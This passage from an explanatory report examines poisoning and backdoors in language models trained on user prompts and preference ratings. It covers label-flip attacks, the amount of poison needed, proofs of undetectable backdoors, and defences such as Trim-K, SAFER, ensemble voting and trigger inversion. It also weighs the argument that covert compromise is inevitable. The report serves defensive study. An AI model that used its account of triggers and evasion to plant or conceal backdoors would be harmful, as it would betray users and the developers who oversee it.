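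For most pairs, the loss is lowest at δ = 0, which leaves ordinary reward-model training. If a label strongly contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs, a nonzero δ reduces the loss more than changing the model would. This caps a pair's influence at λ times the maximum. A label that the model contradicts by a margin of 3 has 95 percent of the maximum influence in ordinary training, but 50 percent with λ = 0.5.

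This assumes that false labels conflict with the rest of the data. A consistent backdoor may not create such a conflict, because no clean pair contains the trigger. Once the reward model learns to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present, the false labels agree with its scores and no longer look like exceptions.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2025) proves guarantees for learning from partly corrupted preferences. The method estimates a range of plausible reward models, then trains the language model to do well under a pessimistic choice from that range. An answer that scores well under only some of the reward models therefore gains little. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how well the data covers the possible prompts and answers, which would be hard to verify for a chatbot.

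#### A defence against deliberate flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) tested a version of DPO designed for deliberately flipped labels. In the simplified kind of model it studied, flipping a pair's label shifts that pair's contribution to training by a fixed amount, which a developer can calculate in advance without knowing which labels are false.

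Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose labels could do the most damage if someone had flipped them. A softer version gives these pairs less weight. If N is the total number of pairs and s is the largest possible shift from any pair that remains, then up to K false labels can change the average training update by at most:

K · s / (N − K)

The guarantee also includes a second term for the harm caused by discarding good data.

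The researchers flipped the labels on 48,000 of the 160,000 preference pairs used for training, or 30 percent. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 means no difference, to measure how far each resulting model was from one trained on clean labels.

| Attack | DPO for comparison | Trim-K | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the most damaging pairs | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

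(All three methods in the second row include an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model.)

Trim-K reduced the damage from the first attack by 88 percent, but that attack targets the kind of pair Trim-K removes. It reduced the damage from the more purposeful second attack by only 9 percent.

The defence is also least convincing at the low poisoning rates a few users could reach. On three datasets, versions with the extra penalty did better than ordinary DPO when attackers flipped 20 to 30 percent of labels, but Yang and colleagues describe 30 percent as a severe stress test. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

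A developer also must choose K without knowing how many labels are false. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method throws away more good data than necessary. The main results come from a small model that chooses among existing answers, so they do not show how well the method would protect a full language model. They also cover only flipped labels, not poisoned prompts or answers.

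### Removing suspect pairs with SAFER

The technique that Shi and colleagues used to choose harmful label flips can also help clean data. They took 32 safety-related features inside a reward model and scored each preference pair by how much more strongly the preferred answer activated them than the rejected answer did. The lowest-scoring pairs contribute least to safety or work against it, so the researchers removed them and trained a new reward model.

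| Pairs removed | 1B safety score, random | 1B safety score, SAFER | 3B safety score, random | 3B safety score, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 2% | 92.6 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| 4% | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

Removing 4 percent worked best for both models. The gain was small, and on the smaller model even random removal moved the score up or down by about a point. Removing more brought no further benefit, which the researchers attribute to the loss of rare but useful borderline cases.

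The removal test used ordinary data with no planted poison, so it shows that the method can find unhelpful labels, but not that it can find an attacker's. The method also looks for particular features, here those related to safety. It would probably not flag a false claim about a company or a preference for insecure code unless the developer had chosen features for those subjects. Since the features come from a reward model trained on the same data, heavy poisoning might distort them.

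### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a proof that an attack below a certain size cannot change a given result. In the simplest kind, the developer assigns every user account to one group by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each group's data, and takes the models' most common answer.

Suppose there are 50 groups, and someone asks the 50 models whether the moon landing was a hoax. Forty-five answer no and 5 answer yes. A hostile account can affect only the model for its own group, however many examples it submits. In the worst case, each hostile account changes one vote from no to yes. With 19 hostile accounts in 19 different groups, the vote would still be 26 to 24 for no. With 20, it could be a tie.

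In general, if the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe from a hostile accounts as long as:

a < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

The guarantee applies to every kind of attack on user data, even if the developer can't recognise the poison and doesn't know the trigger. But the number of accounts it covers depends on the size of the majority. A 28 to 22 vote would have covered only 2 accounts, and even a unanimous vote among 50 models covers only 24. A developer would need at least 1,001 models to cover the 500 accounts that could poison 10 percent of a million ratings under InstructGPT's cap.

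The approach is costly for large language models because the developer has to train that many models and run all of them for each vote. Training only a small set of added parameters for each group would reduce the cost, but each model would still learn from very little data. InstructGPT's 31,144 reinforcement learning prompts would provide about 623 per model if divided into 50 groups, or about 31 if divided into 1,001.

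Voting also suits multiple-choice questions better than free writing, because 50 models will rarely write the same paragraph. The models could vote on one word at a time, but guaranteeing the whole answer would then require a clear majority for every word. If each word independently has a 99 percent chance of getting one, a 200-word answer has only a 13 percent chance of meeting that requirement.

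The groups also have to stay separate throughout training. If a developer trained one reward model on everyone's ratings and used it for all 50 language models, a single account could influence every vote. The models can start from the same pretrained model, but the guarantee would not cover poison in the pretraining data.

### Repairing and searching a finished model

Further training on clean data can weaken or disable a backdoor, as DPO did in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, but it works best when the developer knows which behaviour to correct. Developers can therefore first try to detect whether the model contains a backdoor.

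Reese and colleagues' January 2026 report describes a US intelligence programme that concentrated on this problem because many organisations use models whose training data they cannot inspect. The programme began in 2020 and later extended its work from image and text classifiers to large language models. It identified two main ways of searching a finished model.

Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it assumes that a backdoor leaves a recognisable trace. It worked best on smaller models when the testers had other models for comparison. In large, complex models, the trace can become too faint to detect.

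The second, trigger inversion, works backwards from bad behaviour to find an input that produces it. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, though it needs much more computing power. It depends on the tester having some idea of what bad behaviour looks like and on the search being able to reconstruct the trigger. A tester who searches for inputs that produce harmful instructions might miss one that produces a false financial claim.

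In 2024, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues tested this kind of search in a public competition. Participants had to find a different planted trigger in each of several versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. Each trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Successful teams narrowed the search by comparing the models, since the parts that represent a trigger's words tended to differ between them.

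The competition showed that people can find some backdoors without seeing the poisoned data, but the participants knew that every model had a backdoor, what it did, and that a fixed piece of text set it off. A developer checking for poisoned user data would normally know none of this. The participants could also compare closely related models with different triggers. A developer could compare its model with the previous version, but ordinary training also changes a model in many places.

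Finding a trigger would not prove that someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop similar weaknesses by themselves when they learn misleading shortcuts from their training data. For example, an image model may associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a weakness in the same way as a planted backdoor, so developers have good reason to fix both.

Poisoning remains hardest to detect in large language models. According to the same report, these models have so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. A search for a fixed phrase may miss a trigger that is an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Detectors developed for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another until the researchers reworked them.

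When a search found a backdoor, the programme's methods could reduce its effect, but the developers could not be certain that they had removed it completely without damaging the model's normal performance. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining safeguards, including careful choice of data, filters that operate while the model is in use, and continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour. In June 2026, Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* that safeguards can themselves be poisoned if a developer retrains them on user traffic.

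## The argument that covert compromise cannot be ruled out

Chen and colleagues conclude that if developers train on users' prompts, a covert compromise is "not only feasible but potentially inevitable". They extend this conclusion to every reward model and every base model. The evidence supports the weaker claim that an attack through user data is possible and that a developer would find it hard to prove that none has succeeded. Neither point makes a successful attack likely.

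### Four premises and three conclusions

Chen and colleagues do not set out their reasoning step by step, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Developers train on prompts and ratings from users, some of whom may be hostile.
2. No filter or reward model catches every bad example.
3. A small amount of poison is enough to change how a model behaves.
4. Ordinary tests do not reveal behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

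The first three premises support the conclusion that compromise is possible. If hostile users can contribute data, some of it reaches training, and a small amount is enough to poison a model, then the process cannot guarantee an uncompromised model.

The fourth premise also supports the conclusion that compromise is hard to rule out. If the tests would miss most backdoors, clean test results, like the lack of reported attacks, barely lower the odds that the model has one. But they also give the developer no new reason to think the model is compromised.

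The premises do not show that compromise is inevitable. Compromise also requires someone to attempt the attack, enough poisoned examples to enter training, and their effect to survive later training. Even an imperfect filter can make an attack harder. If a filter misses one bad example in 1,000, an attacker who needs 50 in the training set would have to send about 50,000.

The best case for inevitability comes from repetition. If each new version of a model has the same independent chance a of being compromised, the chance that at least one of k versions is compromised is:

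1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

If a, the chance that any one version is compromised, stays at 1 percent, the chance of at least one compromise is 63 percent after 100 versions and 99 percent after 500. But if better defences halved a with every version, the total chance could never exceed 2 percent (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). Nobody seems to have measured a for a commercial model, and it may be close to zero. The claim by Chen and colleagues is also hard to test, because something "potentially" inevitable may never happen.

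### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction q of ordinary prompts, and a developer tests the model on n prompts drawn at random. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, there is a 99 percent chance that 10,000 tests will all miss it. The table shows how quickly that chance changes with the trigger's frequency.

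| Prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of including it | Triggered prompts per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 3 billion | 1 |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the backdoor always works and the tester always recognises the result. If the backdoor works half the time and the tester notices one bad answer in five, a developer needs ten times as many tests. A tester could easily miss a false claim or a subtle flaw in code.

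Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare behaviour without running billions of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

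Extrapolating from test results could help predict behaviour that becomes gradually more likely as prompts come closer to a dangerous subject. A backdoor may not follow this pattern. If the model behaves normally on every prompt without the exact trigger, the test results show no trend that could be used to predict the backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, even phrases similar to the trigger usually failed to activate the backdoor.

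Another approach is to test models on conversations that resemble real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, Deployment Simulation, whose developers acknowledge that direct testing cannot precisely measure sufficiently rare behaviour. More realistic prompts make the estimate of q more relevant, but they do not make a rare trigger more likely to appear in testing.

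### Common triggers are easier to find

An attacker who wants to affect many people needs a trigger that many people use, such as a well-known name, which makes the attack easier to detect. A trigger that occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts would affect 100,000 of every billion, but 10,000 random test prompts would have a 63 percent chance of including it at least once.

A developer can do much better by choosing its tests. It could list 10,000 well-known people, companies and countries and ask ten questions about each, or 100,000 in total. If a poisoned model gave an obviously bad answer to a quarter of the questions about one name, the developer would see at least one such answer in ten questions 94 percent of the time.

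Slight biases are harder to find, even when the name is famous. Suppose the clean model criticises a politician in 20 percent of its answers and the poisoned model does so in 30 percent. A developer would need about 290 answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it repeated this comparison for 10,000 names, about 500 would look suspicious by chance. Investigating them all would take more work than asking the original questions, and some differences might have innocent causes, such as new facts in the training data.

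The premise about ordinary tests is strongest when the trigger is secret and weakest when the trigger is common and its effect dramatic. The claim of inevitability is weakest for attacks like those of Chen and colleagues, because a developer can guess many of the well-known names that might serve as triggers.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly keep a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

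Their first method works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The researchers also showed that these backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model.

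The second method hides a backdoor even from a tester who can inspect the whole model and its training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, not for language models. Both methods rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

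In both cases the attacker controls the training itself. These proofs show that good test results cannot prove a model safe if its trainer is dishonest. They do not show that user data can create an undetectable backdoor, because a chatbot user cannot choose the random numbers or add a signature checker to the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that attacks based on poisoned data "likely fail to be undetectable", because filters can find statistical traces of the poison. Their evidence comes from spectral filters, but a spectral filter that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried on preference data failed. The suggestion may still be right in principle.

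#### What poisoned data cannot hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more precise answer for backdoors that enter through the labels of poisoned examples. The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The attacker can plant the backdoor only if the model learns this rule from examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples, access to the model and knowledge of the training procedure can learn the rule by repeating the training.

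An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with enough examples can reconstruct any rule the attacker plants. The proof also covers poisoned preference pairs, such as those in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of numbers. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's model recognised new triggers after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

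| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on one position in the sequence | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Combines all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs 82 to 87 percent of the time on their own training data, but did no better than chance on new inputs. Kaneko also repeated the test with three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word patterns as triggers. Attackers were 79 to 90 percent accurate and defenders 80 to 88 percent.

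The main assumption is that the defender already has examples with the trigger. In one experiment, Kaneko instead automatically searched the poisoned model for likely triggers. This worked well when the rule required one or two phrases. With ten phrases, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search was also given the bad response to look for, information that a developer checking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

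The proof therefore does not solve the problem of missed triggers. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. But the result helps a developer that discovers an attack, because it can work out the whole rule instead of blocking one trigger at a time. A developer that keeps its training data may also still have the attacker's examples, though it would first have to identify them.

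The outcome changes if the attacker can design the model's behaviour directly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an attacker who alters a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen input. They proved that an efficient defence exists if the functions are efficiently learnable. They also proved that, under a strong cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence exists for a much broader class of functions that includes essentially any practical computation. This attacker has far more control than a user who contributes training examples.

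### How much poison an attack needs in principle

There are also theoretical limits on how much poisoned data a model can tolerate. None of them gives a reliable number for a commercial chatbot, but they help explain why a small amount is enough in some cases and not in others.

#### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that applies to every possible defence. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, and the training set has N examples. According to the conjecture, the number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate is at most about:

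N / n

The conjecture leaves a constant factor unspecified. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples and the training set has 100,000, the conjectured limit is on the order of 100 poisoned examples, because a random selection of 1,000 would then contain about one poisoned example on average. The learner could no longer count on getting enough clean examples to learn from. Tasks that need fewer examples should be harder to poison.

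The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows what the clean data look like and can add and remove examples, but chatbot users cannot remove other people's data. The proof of the limit covers only some simple classification problems, such as sorting points that form regular clusters, and the limit may not hold for a model that writes free text.

It also concerns a single question the attacker chose in advance. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the extension to general damage treats each question as if it had its own poisoned examples, whereas in a real attack the same poisoned examples affect all questions at once.

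If the conjecture is right, the amount of poison that the best possible defence can tolerate grows with the training set. This is consistent with the experiments in which about the same number of examples created a backdoor in small and large training sets, because those experiments used ordinary training. Wang, Levine and Feizi also cite earlier theoretical work by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that a defence is possible whenever the amount of poison grows more slowly than the training set. A fixed number of poisoned examples meets that condition, so compromise is not inevitable just because a small number can create a backdoor, although developers still have to find a practical defence.

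Another cited result is more favourable to the attacker. If the attacker's goal has a reasonable chance of happening without an attack, replacing roughly √N of the N training examples can be enough. For a million examples, that is about 1,000, or 0.1 percent, ignoring smaller factors in the formula. This attacker must replace clean examples instead of just adding poisoned ones, but the result suggests that it is easier to exploit a model's existing weaknesses than to induce behaviour it never shows.

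#### Adding preference pairs

Limits for preference training depend on how far the attacker wants to move the model. Nika and colleagues proved a minimum number of poisoned preference pairs for DPO. In simplified form, with c clean pairs, the attacker must add at least:

D − c

D grows with the distance between the starting model and the attacker's target, and with the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If D is 5,000 and there are 1,000 clean pairs, the attacker needs at least 4,000 poisoned ones. With 100,000 clean pairs, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no protection.

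The same researchers also proved that a certain number of poisoned pairs is always enough, and that this number grows with the amount of clean data. An attacker may need far fewer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it says an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the original dataset. For large datasets, these proofs leave open whether the minimum is a handful of pairs or a large share of the data.

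They also assume the attacker fully knows the learning process and can write pairs with whatever mathematical properties the attack requires. The models are log-linear, meaning they score answers by adding up fixed features, and are much simpler than real language models.

#### Flipping existing labels

Yang, Xu and Lai's own analysis covers an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset. They also use log-linear models trained with DPO. The number of flipped labels must be at least:

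(G − ε) / (2β)

G measures how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from the attacker's target, and ε is how much of that pull may remain for the attack to count as a success. β is the DPO setting, described earlier, that controls the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If G − ε is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker must flip at least 100 labels.

Clean pairs that contradict the attacker's target add to G, so they can make an attack harder. Unrelated pairs add little, which fits the earlier finding that unrelated clean examples do not dilute a backdoor well.

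The researchers also found conditions under which no attack with K flips can succeed. One of them is:

(G − ε)² > B² · (K + μ · K · (K − 1))

B is the strongest effect of any single flip, and μ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similar the effects of different flips can be. The next table uses the same invented numbers, with B set to 0.2.

| Greatest similarity between flips (μ) | Minimum number of flips |
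|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 312 |
| 0 | 10,000 |

An attack needs the fewest false labels when they all push the model in the same direction. This fits the earlier contrast between random label flips and false labels that share a trigger.

Failing to meet the condition does not mean that an attack exists, and deciding whether any set of flips would work is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues tested their attack methods on real preference data, but they used targets they had constructed to be reachable with 7 flips among 50 pairs or 10 among 401. The tests therefore show that the methods can find a small attack when one exists, but not that most datasets are this easy to corrupt. The attacker also needs to see the whole dataset, which a chatbot user cannot do.

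### The sceptical case

Sceptics can challenge each of the four premises:

| Premise | Sceptical reply |
|---|---|
| Developers train on data from users | Staff often check and select alignment data, so hostile examples may never reach training |
| No filter catches every bad example | A filter only has to keep the poison below the amount that works |
| A small amount of poison is enough | Users do not know which data the developer will select, and honest contributors far outnumber hostile ones |
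| Ordinary tests miss triggered behaviour | Developers can look for likely triggers and inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has acted |

#### Curation by hand

Zhang and colleagues studied pretraining partly because companies' alignment datasets are "often manually verified and heavily curated". They say this makes attacks on alignment data arguably less practical, though more powerful. This is a serious objection to the prompt-only attack, which fails if a person removes the hostile prompts before training.

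A large AI company could also easily afford to check examples by hand. At one minute per example, a million examples would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Checking every answer that a model writes during reinforcement learning would be much harder, since the model may write many answers to each prompt.

However, Zhang and colleagues make the point in passing and present no evidence about how carefully companies check their data, and companies disclose too little for outsiders to know. A checker may also approve a poisoned example that looks harmless, such as a correct answer whose only purpose is to link a name with a certain tone. Souly and colleagues point out that curation often relies on outside contractors, whom an attacker could try to infiltrate. They add that there is less research on how practical it is to poison fine-tuning data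 than web data.

Hand checking would therefore probably stop crude attacks, but it is weak evidence that all attacks would fail.

#### Sampling and dilution

Chen and colleagues assume that a certain fraction of the attackers' prompts will enter training. In practice, users cannot tell which prompts a company selects. This uncertainty matters most to a small group of attackers.

The company in the earlier example draws 20,000 prompts at random from a million. Suppose an attack needs at least 50 of those drawn to be poisoned, the low end of the range for GPT-3.5-turbo. Someone who submits 1,000 poisoned prompts can expect 20 to be drawn, and the chance of reaching 50 is less than one in ten million. Someone who submits 5,000 can expect 100 to be drawn and is almost certain to reach 50.

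Random selection thus protects well against a few casual attackers but not against a group that can submit several times as much data. Having many honest contributors also reduces the chance that the company will select a hostile example, but once enough hostile examples are in the training set, the honest ones may do little to weaken a backdoor.

Companies may not select data at random, which makes the result of an attack even harder to predict. They might select more of the attacker's examples than expected if they prefer unusual or difficult prompts, but almost none if they remove similar prompts or limit how many come from each account. An attacker can try different approaches, but may have to wait for the next version of the model to see whether any worked.

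#### Defenders act second

Souly and colleagues defend publishing their research by noting that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first. The developer can then inspect the data and the model with methods the attacker may not have anticipated, and can keep old data to search again when a new kind of attack becomes known.

This advantage depends on the developer looking. It is also smaller for a company that updates its model every few hours, since the attacker can adapt almost as quickly. But it weakens the claim that compromise is inevitable, which would have to hold against future methods as well as current ones.

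#### No demonstration from start to finish

The sceptics' best argument is against the step from the four premises to a real product. No published study seems to have taken poisoned data from ordinary user accounts through a company's selection, filtering, training and testing to a model in public use. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a successful attack of this kind. Their tests on OpenAI's fine-tuning service came closest to a commercial system, but customers of that service supply the entire training set.

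For an attack to succeed, the attacker's examples must be selected for training, pass the filters and change the model, and the change must last through later training and go undetected in the final tests. If each of these five steps independently had a 90 percent chance of success, the whole attack would succeed 59 percent of the time, or 3 percent of the time if each step had a 50 percent chance. Experiments have shown that individual steps can succeed, but they used different models and gave attackers different amounts of control, so their success rates cannot be multiplied to estimate the risk to a commercial chatbot.

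The lack of a full demonstration is weaker evidence against such an attack than it might appear. An independent researcher who poisoned a live chatbot could harm its users and would probably break the company's rules. Companies could run the test safely on a private copy of their own training process, but they have little incentive to publish a successful attack. In a controlled version of this test, hostile prompts would be submitted through ordinary accounts, and a separate team would try to find the backdoor. That would provide much better evidence than another experiment on a small open model.
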